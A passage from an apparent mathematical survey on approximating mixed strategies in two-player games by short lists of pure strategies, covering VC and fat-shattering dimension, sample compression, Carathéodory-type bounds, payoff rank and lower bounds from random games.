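Shattering d points takes 2^d different functions, so c functions have a VC dimension of at most log₂ c. The new bound is therefore at most a constant factor larger than the ln(c) bound, but that factor matters in practice. With the crude constants above, the new bound gives 8,332 samples for thresholds, and the ln(c) bound is smaller until MAX has about 10^72 replies.

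The two dimensions can be very different. Suppose MIN hides a coin in one of 1,024 boxes, and MAX opens 512 of them and wins if the coin is in one of them. The value is 1/2. The columns are the sets of 512 boxes, and they shatter any 512 boxes, so d* = 512. There are only 1,024 rows, and d = 10. MAX can play optimally with just two pure strategies, a set of 512 boxes and its complement. If MIN uses only k boxes, MAX can open the 512 most likely ones and win with probability at least 512/k, so MIN must use at least 854 boxes to be 0.1-optimal.

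Patrick Assouad proved that d* < 2^(d+1) and d < 2^(d*+1), so d and d* are either both finite or both infinite. For many geometric games both are small. If each player picks a vector in r dimensions from a finite list, and the payoff is 1 when the inner product of the two vectors is positive and 0 otherwise, then d and d* are both at most r. O(r/ε²) vectors per player are then enough, however long the original lists are.

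### Sample compression schemes

Moran and Yehudayoff needed short lists for sample compression, a problem in learning theory. Suppose an unknown function from a class of VC dimension d labels many examples positive or negative. A compression scheme keeps a few of the labelled examples, perhaps with some extra bits, and a fixed rule then recovers the labels of all the others. For instance, if the function is an axis-parallel rectangle, at most four positive examples determine the smallest such rectangle around all the positive ones, and that rectangle labels every example correctly.

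Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced these schemes in 1986. They proved that a class with a scheme of bounded size is learnable, and asked whether every class of finite VC dimension has one. Moran and Yehudayoff used a game to prove that it does. MIN picks a hypothesis that a standard learning algorithm produces from some O(d) of the labelled examples. MAX picks an example, and MIN loses 1 if the hypothesis labels it wrongly.

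For any distribution over the examples, some hypothesis errs with probability at most 1/3, because O(d) examples are enough to learn to that accuracy. The value of the game is therefore at most 1/3, so MIN has a mixture of hypotheses that errs with probability at most 1/3 on every example. Sampling from this mixture with ε = 1/8 gives O(d*) hypotheses. At most 11/24 of them are wrong on any given example, so their majority vote is right on every example. The scheme stores the examples that produced each hypothesis, O(d·d*) in total, plus bits recording which examples belong to which hypothesis.

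Earlier schemes of this kind kept about d·log m of the m examples, and the log m factor came from a union bound over the examples. Replacing that factor with d* made the size independent of m, but d* can be exponential in d, so the general bound is 2^O(d).

Cai, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Quadratic Sample Compression for All VC Classes*, reduced the number of examples to O(d²·log² d), with a proof that a multi-agent AI system found autonomously. Their scheme stores a set of unlabelled examples instead of a short list of hypotheses. For each way the class can label these examples, the first function in a fixed order that gives those labels gets a vote. The number of voters can be exponential in d, but the stored examples describe all of them. Another O(d·log d) labelled examples are enough to recompute the voters' weights, so a mixture can have a short description even when its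 support is large.

*Proper sample compression schemes for VC classes* (Chernikov, 2026) uses short lists of strategies for both players to build a compression scheme of size 2^O(d). The scheme always reconstructs a function from the original class, whereas a majority vote may not belong to the class. Whether O(d) examples always suffice is still open.

### Approximation without a value

Sampling replaces a given mixed strategy with a short list of pure strategies, but it does not guarantee that a good mixed strategy exists. Von Neumann's theorem provides one in a finite game, whereas an infinite game may have no value even when its VC dimension is 1.

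In the larger-integer game, each player picks a positive integer and the larger one wins, with ties going to MAX. This is the threshold game played on the integers, so 35 samples approximate any mixed strategy of MIN's to within 0.1 against every reply. But the lower value is 0 and the upper value is 1, as with numbers from [0,∞). The approximation doesn't help MIN, because MAX can beat any mixed strategy with probability arbitrarily close to 1 by picking a large enough integer.

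The threshold game on [0,1] has a value because MAX can play 1, but it has no value if we remove 1 from both players' sets. A subgame restricts each player to some of their pure strategies, so this example shows that a game with a value can contain a subgame without one. For this reason, the cleanest theorems describe the games in which every subgame has a value.

### Which 0/1 games have a value

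Hanneke, Livni and Moran (2021), in *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax*, proved that the larger-integer game is the only obstacle when the VC dimension is finite. An infinite triangular subgame consists of two infinite sequences, x₁, x₂, … for MIN and y₁, y₂, … for MAX, such that u(x_i, y_j) is 1 if i ≤ j and 0 if i > j. Their theorem, with the usual measurability conditions on the payoff and the subgames, is this:

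In a 0/1 game of finite VC dimension, the upper and lower values agree in every subgame if and only if the game has no infinite triangular subgame. This remains true if both players may use only mixed strategies with finite support.

The proof uses sampling to show that a value exists. Suppose the lower value α is less than the upper value β. The players take turns adding mixed strategies, each with finite support. Each new MIN strategy keeps the payoff at or below (2α + β)/3 against every pure strategy MAX has used so far. Each new MAX strategy keeps it at or above (α + 2β)/3 against every pure strategy MIN has used so far. Since the VC dimension is finite, sampling keeps all these supports below a fixed size proportional to 1/(β − α)².

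The payoffs between any two supports then form a 0/1 table of bounded size, and only finitely many such tables exist. By Ramsey's theorem, the players' sequences contain an infinite subsequence in which every pair gives the same tables. In this subsequence, MAX's later strategies do better against MIN's earlier ones than MAX's earlier strategies do against MIN's later ones, so some position in the table holds a 1 in the first case and a 0 in the second. Taking the pure strategies at that position from alternate members of the subsequence gives an infinite triangular subgame.

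When the theorem applies, MIN has a mixture with finite support that guarantees at most V + ε for any ε > 0, and sampling from it gives a list of O(d*/ε²) strategies that raises this bound by at most another ε. There may be no exactly optimal strategy. In Hanneke and colleagues' game "Guess My Number", MAX wins by picking the same integer as MIN. MIN can hold the payoff to 1/N by picking uniformly from the first N integers, so V = 0. No strategy achieves 0, because every mixture gives some integer positive probability.

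For learning, Hanneke and colleagues require finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stronger condition than finite VC dimension. Suppose an adversary picks examples one at a time and reveals each label after the learner predicts it, keeping all the labels consistent with some function in the class. The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of mistakes the adversary can force. It is never smaller than the VC dimension. For thresholds on the integers it is infinite, because the adversary can start with an arbitrarily large range, repeatedly ask about the middle of what remains, and say the learner's answer is wrong each time.

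If the Littlestone dimension is finite, triangular subgames have bounded size, so every such game has a value, and finite mixtures come arbitrarily close to it. Hanneke and colleagues use this to build a learner that predicts only by majority votes over O(d*) functions from the class, and whose number of mistakes is within a constant factor of the smallest possible.

A finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose each player picks a room n and a number from 1 to n, and MAX wins if the rooms match and MIN's number is at most MAX's. This game has triangular subgames of every finite size, so its Littlestone dimension is infinite. But it has no infinite triangular subgame, because each room has finitely many numbers. MIN can randomize over many rooms and keep the expected payoff as close to 0 as desired.

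### Without a bound on the VC dimension

*The minimax property in infinite two-person win-lose games* (Holzman, 2023) removes the assumption about VC dimension. It proves that every subgame of a 0/1 game has a value if and only if no subgame is a copy of the larger-integer game.

The proof first treats games with countably many strategies. Each of MAX's strategies is an infinite sequence of 0s and 1s, with one entry for each of MIN's strategies. Holzman adds all the limits of these sequences, which makes the set compact, and finds a distribution over the larger set that guarantees MAX the limit of the values of finite games. If the game contains no copy of the larger-integer game, each added limit can be replaced by a finite mixture of MAX's original strategies that wins with probability at least 1 − ε against every MIN strategy that the limit beats. A construction from Hanneke and colleagues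 extends the result to uncountable games.

Copies of the larger-integer game can be hard to spot, so Holzman lists simple conditions that rule them out. One is that each pure strategy of one player loses to only finitely many of the opponent's. Another is that, for some fixed N, each pure strategy of one player beats at most N of the opponent's. "Guess My Number" meets the second condition with N = 1. The larger-integer game fails it because each integer beats only finitely many others, but no fixed N works for all of them.

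Holzman also gives a condition on a single game, regardless of its subgames. Suppose MAX in a countable game can also use every strategy that is no better than an existing one against each of MIN's choices. If, for every infinite sequence of ever stronger strategies, MAX then has a strategy at least as good as all of them, the game has a value and MAX has an exactly optimal strategy. In the larger-integer game, MAX would need ∞ as a strategy to meet this condition. Even when the condition holds, the optimal strategy may be complicated. In one such game, MAX's only optimal mixture uses infinitely many pure strategies, some with irrational probabilities.

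Without finite VC dimension, a value no longer implies short lists. In the coin-hiding game with infinitely many rooms, room n has 2n boxes. MIN picks a room and a box in it, MAX picks a room and opens half of its boxes, and MAX wins by finding the coin. Each box belongs to a finite room, so only finitely many of MAX's strategies can find the coin there, and every subgame has a value. But in the subgame that confines both players to room n, MIN must mix over at least five sixths of the boxes to be 0.1-optimal, so no single list length works for all the subgames. The larger-integer game, conversely, has short lists for every mixture but no value.

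### Payoffs between 0 and 1

For payoffs with values anywhere in [0,1], the fat-shattering dimension replaces the VC dimension. A family of functions shatters a set of points with margin γ if we can assign a level to each point so that, for every yes/no labelling of the points, some function in the family is at least γ above the level at each yes point and at least γ below it at each no point. The dimension fat(γ) is the size of the largest such set. For functions with values 0 and 1, it equals the VC dimension at every margin up to 1/2.

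The fat-shattering dimension covers both nets and thresholds. Two functions that give different labels to a shattered point differ by at least 2γ there, so no element of a net with radius r < γ can be within r of both. This means fat(γ) is at most log₂ N(r), so any game with finite nets has a finite fat-shattering dimension at every margin. In Kuhn's game, MAX's functions can take any pattern of 0s and 1s on any finite list of numbers, so the dimension is infinite for every margin up to 1/2.

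Chaining gives lists of length of order I/ε², where I = (∫₀¹ √fat(γ) dγ)². In *Online Learning and Solving Infinite Games with an ERM Oracle*, Assos, Attias and colleagues (2023) use the same integral to bound the work of an algorithm that finds approximate equilibria in infinite games. For 0/1 payoffs, I is proportional to the VC dimension, which recovers the bound of Moran and Yehudayoff.

Whether a value exists again depends on a different dimension, the sequential version of the fat-shattering dimension. As in Littlestone's game, the adversary chooses each point after seeing how the learner did on the last one, but now it also names a level, and the true function must lie at least γ above or below that level. In *Fast Rates for Nonparametric Online Learning* (2021), Daskalakis and Golowich prove, without assuming compactness or continuity, that the game has a value if this dimension is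 finite at every margin γ.

Holzman reports an exact characterisation by Steve Hanneke for bounded payoffs. Every subgame has a value if and only if there are no infinite sequences x₁, x₂, … and y₁, y₂, … for which the payoffs u(x_i, y_j) with i < j all exceed those with i > j by at least some fixed positive amount. Continuous games on compact sets meet this condition because any two infinite sequences have subsequences that converge to some x and y, so the payoffs with i < j and those with i > j both approach u(x,y).

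## Payoffs of low rank: equilibria with few strategies

The number of sampled strategies grows in proportion to 1/ε², and in general sampling never reaches the value exactly. For some payoffs, a geometric argument shows that each player can reach the value exactly by mixing a few pure strategies, even when the strategy sets are infinite.

Suppose MAX has c replies. Each pure strategy of MIN has c payoffs, one against each reply, which are the coordinates of a point in c-dimensional space. If MIN plays x with probability 1/3 and x′ with probability 2/3, the expected payoffs form a point on the segment between the points of x and x′. The points of all MIN's mixed strategies therefore fill the convex hull of the pure strategies' points. MIN wants the point of the hull whose largest coordinate is smallest, and that coordinate equals V.

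Many of MIN's mixtures can correspond to the same point, and any given reply by MAX has the same payoff against all of them. MIN can therefore look for one that uses the fewest pure strategies.

### Carathéodory's theorem

Constantin Carathéodory proved in 1907 that every point in the convex hull of a set in m-dimensional space is a weighted average of at most m + 1 points of the set. In the plane, for example, every point of a convex polygon lies in a triangle formed by three of its corners.

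The proof starts with a weighted average of n points z₁, …, z_n, where n ≥ m + 2. Some numbers t₁, …, t_n, not all zero, satisfy t₁ + … + t_n = 0 and t₁z₁ + … + t_n z_n = 0, because these are only m + 1 linear equations in n unknowns. Subtracting a multiple of the t's from the weights changes neither the total weight nor the average. We increase the multiple until one weight reaches zero, drop that point, and repeat until m + 1 points remain.

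Bansal and Nikolov (2026), in *Discrepancy Theory*, give an example that needs all m + 1 points. The set consists of the origin and the m points that have one coordinate equal to 1 and the others equal to 0, and the target has every coordinate equal to 1/(m+1). Without the point whose i-th coordinate is 1, the i-th coordinate of any average would be 0. Without the origin, the coordinates of any average would add up to 1 instead of m/(m+1).

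In a finite game where MAX has c replies, the theorem gives MIN an optimal mixture of at most c + 1 strategies. In fact c strategies are enough, which is the bound that Kalyanaraman and Umans state. This is because MIN's optimal point lies on the boundary of the hull, since otherwise MIN could lower all c payoffs at once, and a boundary point lies in a face of dimension at most c − 1. If MAX has infinitely many replies, the points have infinitely many coordinates, and the theorem helps only if the payoffs have further structure.

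### Payoffs that are sums of products

A game on compact strategy sets is separable if its payoff is a finite sum of products

u(x,y) = f₁(x)h₁(y) + f₂(x)h₂(y) + … + f_m(x)h_m(y)

of continuous functions that each depend on one player's strategy. All finite games and all games with polynomial payoffs on intervals are separable. Melvin Dresher, Samuel Karlin and Lloyd Shapley introduced the class around 1950, and it excludes oddities such as Gross's game, in which both players must play the Cantor measure.

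In a separable game, for every mixed strategy of MIN there is a mixture of at most m + 1 pure strategies with the same expected payoff against every reply. Stein and colleagues prove this as follows. Let f_i(p) be the average of f_i(x) when MIN draws x from p. The expected payoff against y is then f₁(p)h₁(y) + … + f_m(p)h_m(y), so p affects the payoff only through the point (f₁(p), …, f_m(p)) in m-dimensional space. The pure strategies give a set of such points, which is a curve if X is an interval.

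Finite mixtures of pure strategies approximate p, so the point of p is a limit of points in the convex hull of this set. The set is compact because X is compact and the functions are continuous, and in finitely many dimensions the convex hull of a compact set is closed. The point of p therefore lies in the hull, and Carathéodory's theorem gives the result.

Replacing an optimal strategy in this way gives another that is exactly optimal. The same holds for MAX, so every separable game has an exact equilibrium in which each player uses at most m + 1 pure strategies. This bound does not depend on ε or the sizes of the strategy sets.

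Suppose both players pick numbers in [0,1] and the payoff is

u(x,y) = cos(2π(x−y)) = cos(2πx)·cos(2πy) + sin(2πx)·sin(2πy).

With m = 2, the bound is three strategies. MIN's pure strategies form the unit circle, and the mixtures fill the disc. MIN's uniform mixture is the centre, where the payoff is 0 against every reply. MAX can also guarantee 0 by playing uniformly, so V = 0. Mixing two opposite points, such as 0 and 1/2, with equal probability also gives the centre, because their payoffs cos(2πy) and −cos(2πy) cancel. Two points are enough to replace any mixture in this game, since every point of the disc lies on a chord.

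Sampling does much worse. If MIN draws k numbers uniformly, the average of their points on the circle is typically about 1/√k from the centre, and MAX's best reply earns exactly that distance. Reducing the error to 0.1 therefore takes about 100 draws.

### Rank

A payoff can often be written with fewer products. The rank of a two-player zero-sum game for MIN is the smallest r for which

u(x,y) = h₀(y) + g₁(x)h₁(y) + … + g_r(x)h_r(y).

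The term h₀(y) does not count toward r, because MIN has no influence on it. Stein and colleagues show that MIN needs at most r + 1 pure strategies. This extends a theorem by Lipton, Markakis and Mehta about finite games. In a finite game, r is at most the rank of the payoff table, so if each player has a million strategies and the table has rank 3, each player needs at most four. In the game with a million boxes, r is 999,999, so the bound is one million, and MIN does need every box to play exactly optimally.

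Their polynomial example is not zero-sum, so each player has a separate payoff. The players pick x and y in [−1,1]. The first receives 2xy + 3y³ − 2x³ − x − 3x²y², and the second receives 2x²y² − 4y³ − x² + 4y + x²y. Neither payoff contains a power of x or y above the third, so both can be written using the functions 1, x, x² and x³ and the same powers of y. The theorem with m = 4 then gives at most five strategies for each player.

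Using rank lowers these bounds to two and four. The second player's payoff equals x²(2y² + y − 1) plus terms that depend only on y, so it depends on x only through x². This gives rank 1, so the first player needs at most two strategies. The first player's payoff depends on y through y, y² and y³. This gives rank 3, so the second player needs at most four strategies.

Only the opponent's payoff matters in this count. In an equilibrium, a player does equally well with each of the pure strategies they mix, so they can shift probability among them as long as the opponent's payoffs stay the same. Stein and colleagues computed an equilibrium of this game numerically. The first player plays −1 with probability 0.553 and otherwise plays 0.115, while the second always plays 0.717.

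In a zero-sum game, a player whose rank is 1 and whose strategy set is connected (an interval, for example) can replace any mixture with a single pure strategy, because a connected set of points on a line is convex. Stein, Ozdaglar and Parrilo (2010), in *Structure of Extreme Correlated Equilibria*, study the game with payoff xy on [−1,1], where a strategy is optimal exactly when its mean is 0, so MIN can play 0. If the players may choose only −1 or 1, the game becomes matching pennies, where the rank is still 1 but each player needs both strategies.

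### When the rank is infinite

A continuous game has finite rank exactly when it is separable, so the argument from rank applies only to separable games. Gross's game, for example, must have infinite rank. But a game of infinite rank can still have simple optimal strategies. In the distance game |x−y|, which has infinite rank, MIN has an optimal pure strategy and MAX needs to mix only two pure strategies.

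Stein and colleagues give a more extreme example. Each player picks an infinite sequence of numbers in [0,1], and the payoff is the sum of 2^(−i)x_i y_i over all i. The rank is infinite, yet every mixed strategy has the same payoffs as the pure strategy that plays its average sequence. In a game of finite rank, a player can always replace a mixture with a payoff-equivalent mixture of finitely many of the same strategies, but here the average sequence may not be one of the strategies in the original mixture.

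### Payoffs that are nearly separable

Small supports also work when the payoff is only close to a separable one. Suppose w is separable with m products and |u(x,y) − w(x,y)| ≤ ε/2 for every x and y. Take any mixed strategy p of MIN, and let p′ be a mixture of at most m + 1 pure strategies with the same payoffs as p under w. Then

u(p′,y) ≤ w(p′,y) + ε/2 = w(p,y) + ε/2 ≤ u(p,y) + ε

for every y. If p is optimal under u, then p′ is ε-optimal. The same steps with the signs reversed show that u(p′,y) is also at least u(p,y) − ε, so p′ imitates p from both sides.

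Consider the payoff cos(3xy) on the unit square. As a game it is trivial, since MAX gets the largest possible payoff, 1, by playing y = 0. It is still a good test of how many strategies MIN needs to imitate an arbitrary mixture. The cosine has the series

cos(3xy) = 1 − (3xy)²/2! + (3xy)⁴/4! − (3xy)⁶/6! + (3xy)⁸/8! − …

If we stop the series after the eighth power, the error is at most the next term, 3¹⁰/10!, or about 0.0163. The truncated series is a constant plus four products, with x², x⁴, x⁶ and x⁸ as MIN's functions. Five strategies are therefore enough for MIN to match any mixture to within 0.033 against every y.

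The sampling argument can give the same guarantee if we use a net and count errors in both directions. The payoff has a range of about 2 and Lipschitz constant 3, and the last column of the table shows the list length the argument requires.

| Last power kept | Strategies needed | Error | Sampled strategies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0.33 | about 120 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.033 | about 17,000 |
| 10 | 6 | 0.0022 | about 4.9 million |
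| 12 | 7 | 0.00011 | about 2.5 billion |

Each additional strategy reduces the error by a factor of ten or more, because the factorials grow so quickly.

The advantage over sampling shrinks and then disappears as the dimension grows. If x and y are points of the unit ball in d dimensions and the payoff is cos(3x·y), where x·y is the inner product, the same truncation gives the same error, but MIN's functions are now all the products of two, four, six or eight coordinates of x. In ten dimensions the bound is 30,086 strategies, compared with about 186,000 for sampling. In 20 dimensions it is about 2.4 million, compared with about 370,000 for sampling.

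Polynomials can approximate any continuous payoff on closed and bounded strategy sets, so this method always gives a finite support for such payoffs, though possibly a very large one. It fails when the payoff has a jump. In the threshold game, the payoffs 0 and 1 occur arbitrarily close together, so every continuous w is off by at least 1/2 somewhere and the error bound ε is at least 1. Yet 35 sampled numbers are enough to approximate any mixture in that game to within 0.1.

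### The cost of equal probabilities

Carathéodory's theorem gives mixtures with unequal probabilities, so they are generally not k-uniform. If the required probabilities are irrational, no k-uniform mixture can match them exactly for any k. Approximating them is easier, and the proof for Euclidean distance takes only a few lines.

Let z be a weighted average of points in the unit ball, in any number of dimensions. Draw k of these points independently, using the weights as probabilities. Each draw has expectation z, so when we expand the squared distance between z and the average of the draws, the cross terms have expectation zero. The remaining terms have total expectation at most 1/k. Some list of k points, repeats allowed, therefore has an average within 1/√k of z.

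This is the approximate Carathéodory theorem for Euclidean distance. Its bound does not depend on the dimension. Mirrokni, Paes Leme and colleagues (2015), in *Tight Bounds for Approximate Carathéodory and Beyond*, trace it to Albert Novikoff's 1962 analysis of the perceptron, an early learning algorithm. Researchers have rediscovered the theorem several times since, and functional analysts know it as Maurey's lemma.

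Suppose a game's payoff is the inner product of two vectors f(x) and h(y), each of length at most 1. Moving MIN's average vector by δ then changes the payoff by at most δ against every reply. So MIN can approximate any mixture to within 0.1 by playing 100 strategies with equal probabilities, even if the vectors have infinitely many coordinates and MAX has infinitely many replies. This bound doesn't involve ln(c) or a covering number.

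In low dimensions, a well-chosen list does better than a random one. Tinarrage (2026), in *Sharp approximate Carathéodory theorem and application to iterated Delaunay refinement*, proves that in d dimensions the worst-case error of the best list of k points is

√(j(d+1−j)/d) / k,

where j is the smaller of k and (d+1)/2 rounded down. In the plane this is 1/k, so in the cosine game on the circle ten strategies with equal probabilities imitate any mixture to within 0.1. In ten dimensions, 18 are enough for that accuracy, and 11 with unequal probabilities are enough for an exact match.

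Reis and Rothvoss (2022), in *Approximate Carathéodory bounds via Discrepancy Theory*, describe a way to choose such lists. They start with exact weights, written as multiples of 1/(k·2^L) for some large L. They move each odd multiple up or down by 1/(k·2^L), choosing the directions so that the changes to the average nearly cancel. All the weights are then multiples of 1/(k·2^(L−1)). After L such rounds the weights are multiples of 1/k, which gives a uniform list.

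Choosing the directions is a problem in discrepancy theory, which studies how evenly a collection can be split in two. Random directions cancel reasonably well, but carefully chosen ones cancel better. For c replies and a list of k ≤ c strategies, Reis and Rothvoss get an error of order √(ln(2c/k)/k), and they note that independent draws cannot achieve this bound. Ordinary sampling gives an error of order √(ln(c)/k), so the gain is large only when k is close to c.

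### From geometry back to the logarithm

For a general finite game, we measure distance by the largest error over the c coordinates, because MIN needs a small error against every reply. Euclidean distance can exceed this error by a factor of √c.

The s-norm of a vector z (most authors write p for s) is (|z₁|^s + … + |z_c|^s)^(1/s). It equals the Euclidean length for s = 2 and approaches the largest absolute value of any coordinate as s grows. Siddharth Barman proved in 2015 that if s is at least 2 and the points lie in a ball of radius D in the s-norm, some uniform list of at most 4sD²/ε² points has an average within ε of the target. This bound also holds in any dimension. Mirrokni and colleagues proved that the order sD²/ε² is the best possible for a bound that does not depend on the dimension.

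The logarithmic bound for games follows if we choose s = ln(c), for c at least 8. Subtract 1/2 from all payoffs, so that every coordinate lies between −1/2 and 1/2. The s-norm of a payoff vector is then at most c^(1/s)/2. Since c^(1/ln c) = e, every vector lies in a ball of radius e/2, however large c is. Barman's theorem therefore gives a list of at most

4·ln(c)·(e/2)²/ε² = e²·ln(c)/ε²

strategies whose average is within ε of MIN's optimal point in the s-norm. No coordinate is larger than the s-norm, so the error is at most ε against each reply.

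This bound has the same form as the one that follows directly from Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, but its constant is worse. For a million replies and ε = 0.1, it requires about 10,200 strategies instead of 691. However, this derivation shows where the logarithm comes from. The geometric theorem doesn't depend on the dimension, but s has to grow with ln(c) for the s-norm to be close to the largest coordinate.

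Mirrokni and colleagues also find a case in which the number of points grows only with the logarithm of 1/ε. If the polytope contains a ball of radius r around the target, on the order of (D²s/r²)·log(r/ε) points with unequal weights are enough. This does not help with an optimal strategy in a finite game, because the strategy's payoff point lies on the boundary of the hull.

Unequal weights don't improve the general bounds much either. Ivanov and Kadets (2026), in *Optimality of no-dimensional bounds in Banach spaces*, show that every weighted average of k out of N perpendicular unit vectors is at least (1 − k/N)/√k from the centre of all N. When N is much larger than k, this bound nearly equals the 1/√k that equal weights achieve.

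They also show that the logarithm cannot simply be dropped when the error is the largest coordinate. In game form, MIN picks one of 20 objects, MAX labels every object +1 or −1, and MIN pays the label of the chosen object. MAX has 2²⁰ replies, about a million. If MIN imitates the uniform mixture with only ten objects, in any proportions, MAX can label those ten +1 and the other ten −1. MIN then pays 1, but would pay 0 on average with the uniform mixture. The error is half the payoff range, although ten is about 0.7 times the natural logarithm of the number of replies.

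This example limits how well a short list can imitate a mixed strategy, but not how well it can play, because MAX can label every object +1, which makes V = 1 and every strategy of MIN's optimal. Proving that a nearly optimal strategy needs a long list requires a game in which MAX has no such reply.

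## Lower bounds, and games that are not zero-sum

Althöfer gave such a game in the same paper as the sampling bound. It is the coin-hiding game from the discussion of VC dimension. MIN hides a coin in one of 2b boxes, and MAX opens b boxes and wins if the coin is in one of them. *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application* (Babichenko, Barman and Peretz, 2013) uses this game to show that every kind of approximate equilibrium it considers needs a support that grows with the logarithm of the number of strategies.

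The game's value is 1/2. MAX can open the b boxes that MIN uses most, so by the earlier count an ε-optimal strategy for MIN must use at least 2b/(1 + 2ε) boxes. MAX has c < 4^b replies, so b > 0.72·ln(c), and MIN needs more than 1.44·ln(c)/(1 + 2ε) boxes. The logarithm in the sampling bound is therefore necessary for every ε below 1/2.

This game does not show whether the factor 1/ε² is necessary, because MIN never needs more than all 2b boxes. With 1,024 boxes and ε = 0.1, the sampling method uses about 35,000 draws.

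Random draws need the factor 1/ε² even in the smallest games. In matching pennies, the share of heads among k random tosses typically differs from 1/2 by about 1/(2√k), so a typical error of 0.1 takes about 25 tosses. But a list with one head and one tail is exactly optimal. To prove that every list needs length of order 1/ε², we need a game in which no list does much better than a random one of the same length.

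### Random games

Klein and Young's *On the Number of Iterations for Dantzig-Wolfe Optimization and Packing-Covering Approximation Algorithms* shows that almost any game drawn at random in the following way gives a lower bound. MIN has n pure strategies, MAX has c, and each payoff is independently 1 with probability v, for some v below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. They announced the result in 1999 and published it in full in 2015.

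Fix any δ between 0 and 1/2. If c and n are large enough for that δ, and n is at most c^(1/δ), then with probability 1 − O(1/c²) the value V is close to v, and every strategy that keeps MIN's loss within a factor 1 + ε of V uses at least

δ·ln(c)/(1000·v·ε²)

pure strategies. A single table has this property for a whole range of ε at once. The largest allowed ε is 1/10, and the smallest is the one at which ln(c)/(vε²) reaches c^(1/2−δ) or n/9, whichever comes first.

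The proof has four steps.

1. Each player can hold the payoff near v by choosing uniformly from all their strategies, so V is close to v.
2. Fix a list of ℓ strategies for MIN. Against most replies, their payoffs average about v, but MAX has many replies, and a few have noticeably more 1s by chance. The probability that a given reply averages at least (1 + 5ε)v is at least about e^(−225ε²vℓ). If ℓ is a small enough multiple of ln(c)/(vε²), at least about c^(1−δ) replies are this lucky.
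3. Let MAX choose uniformly among the lucky replies. All ℓ strategies on the list are equally likely to have contributed the extra 1s, so each of them loses at least about (1 + 3ε)v on average. MIN therefore loses at least that much however the list is weighted.
4. For a given list, step 3 fails with probability at most n^(−2ℓ). There are at most n^ℓ lists, so by the union bound there is almost certainly no list for which it fails.

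Step 3 is a discrepancy argument, because it relies on how unevenly the 1s fall in a narrow strip of a random table.

The result matches the upper bound of order ln(c)/(Vε²) for relative error, so neither bound can be improved by more than a constant factor within the stated range. If v is just below 1/2, a relative error of ε is an additive error of about ε/2, so the additive bound ln(c)/(2ε²) is also optimal up to a constant factor.

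However, the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. For c = 10^16, v ≈ 1/2, δ = 1/4 and ε = 0.1, an additive error of 0.05, sampling needs 7,368 strategies. The lower bound, if it already applies at this size, guarantees only that MIN needs at least two.

More careful estimates in the same proof nearly close this gap for very large games. Suppose both players have c strategies, every payoff is a fair coin toss, and the additive error is 0.1. The probability that ℓ tosses average at least 0.6 is about e^(−0.0201ℓ), up to a factor that changes much more slowly, and Hoeffding's bound for it is e^(−0.02ℓ). If ℓ is 99% of ln(c)/0.02, the expected number of lucky replies is still a small positive power of c. For large enough c this exceeds any fixed power of ln(c), and steps 3 and 4 work as before. So when c is enormous, MIN needs at least 99% as many strategies as the sampling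 bound gives.

### When the value is tiny

In the identity-matrix game, MAX wins by picking the same box as MIN. To keep the expected payoff within 10% of the game's value, MIN must use more than 90% of the boxes. Klein and Young cite an observation by Michael Grigoriadis and Leonid Khachiyan that even a crude approximation takes many boxes. With a million boxes, MIN needs half a million to keep the expected payoff within twice the value.

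MAX needs even more strategies and must use all million boxes to get within any constant factor of the value, because MIN can choose any box MAX leaves out and hold the payoff to 0. The game is not covered by Klein and Young's theorem, which requires 1/V to be much smaller than √c.

A relative error is less of a problem when the value is a sizeable fraction of the largest payoff. *Solving Zero-sum Games using Best Response Oracles with Applications to Search Games* (Hellerstein, Lidbetter and Pirutinsky, 2018) studies games in which a hider puts an object in one of n boxes and a searcher opens them in some order, paying a cost for each, until the object is found. If every box costs 1 and n = 1,000, the value is 500.5, about half the largest payoff. The searcher can achieve it by taking any order and using that order or its reverse with equal probability.

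The hider still needs a long list, but for Althöfer's reason, since the searcher can choose among 1,000! orders. If the hider uses only k boxes, the searcher can open those first, starting with the most likely, and find the hider after opening at most (k + 1)/2 boxes on average. The hider therefore has to use at least 909 boxes to come within a factor of 1.1 of the value.

### Lipschitz payoffs

Klein and Young's theorem is about finite tables, but a short derivation extends it to Lipschitz games. The earlier sketch, which embedded a finite game in a cube, required a large Lipschitz constant. Halving the payoffs makes the construction work for every L ≥ 1.

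Suppose MAX picks y from the cube [0,1]^d, with distances in the maximum norm. Take the points whose coordinates are all multiples of 1/L. There are c = (⌊L⌋ + 1)^d of them, and any two are at least 1/L apart. Call them z₁, …, z_c, take any finite game with payoffs a(x,j) in [0,1] and c replies for MAX, and set

u(x,y) = the largest of 0 and a(x,j)/2 − L·|y − z_j|, over all j.

For each x, u(x,y) is the largest of several functions of y with slope at most L, so it is L-Lipschitz in y. At z_j it equals a(x,j)/2. The term for z_j is positive only within 1/(2L) of z_j, so at most one term is positive at any y. If that is the term for z_j, then u(x,y) is at most a(x,j)/2 for every x, so MAX never gains by playing outside the chosen points. The worst-case loss of any mixed strategy for MIN is therefore exactly half its worst-case loss in the finite game.

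An ε-optimal strategy in the Lipschitz game is then 2ε-optimal in the finite one. If the finite game is one of Klein and Young's random tables with v just below 1/2, MIN needs a support of order

ln(c)/ε² = d·ln(⌊L⌋ + 1)/ε².

The upper bound from chaining is of order d·(1 + log L)/ε², so the two agree up to a constant. The derivation has three conditions:

- ε is at most about 1/40. An error of 2ε in a finite game with value about 1/2 is a relative error of 4ε, and the theorem covers relative errors up to 1/10.
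- The number of points, (⌊L⌋ + 1)^d, is large and somewhat greater than 1/ε⁴.
- MIN has at least on the order of ln(c)/ε² pure strategies.

The payoff can also be Lipschitz in x. If MIN also picks from a cube, we can place MIN's strategies at points 1/L apart and let the payoff rise with slope L as x moves away from the nearest point, up to a maximum of 1/2. MIN then never gains by leaving these points.

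With L = 1, the chosen points are the 2^d corners of the cube. The value ε = 0.1 is too large for the theorem as stated, but the coin-toss calculation shows that for large d some 1-Lipschitz game requires more than 8d strategies, while chaining shows that 63d are always enough. These are worst-case bounds, and in the distance game, which also has L = 1, one strategy is enough for MIN.

### Games in which both players can gain

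Outside zero-sum games, each player has a separate payoff, and the game generally has no value that a player can guarantee. How good a strategy is depends on what the other player does, so we can't approximate each player's strategy separately and combine the results without further argument. The goal is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain more than ε by deviating.

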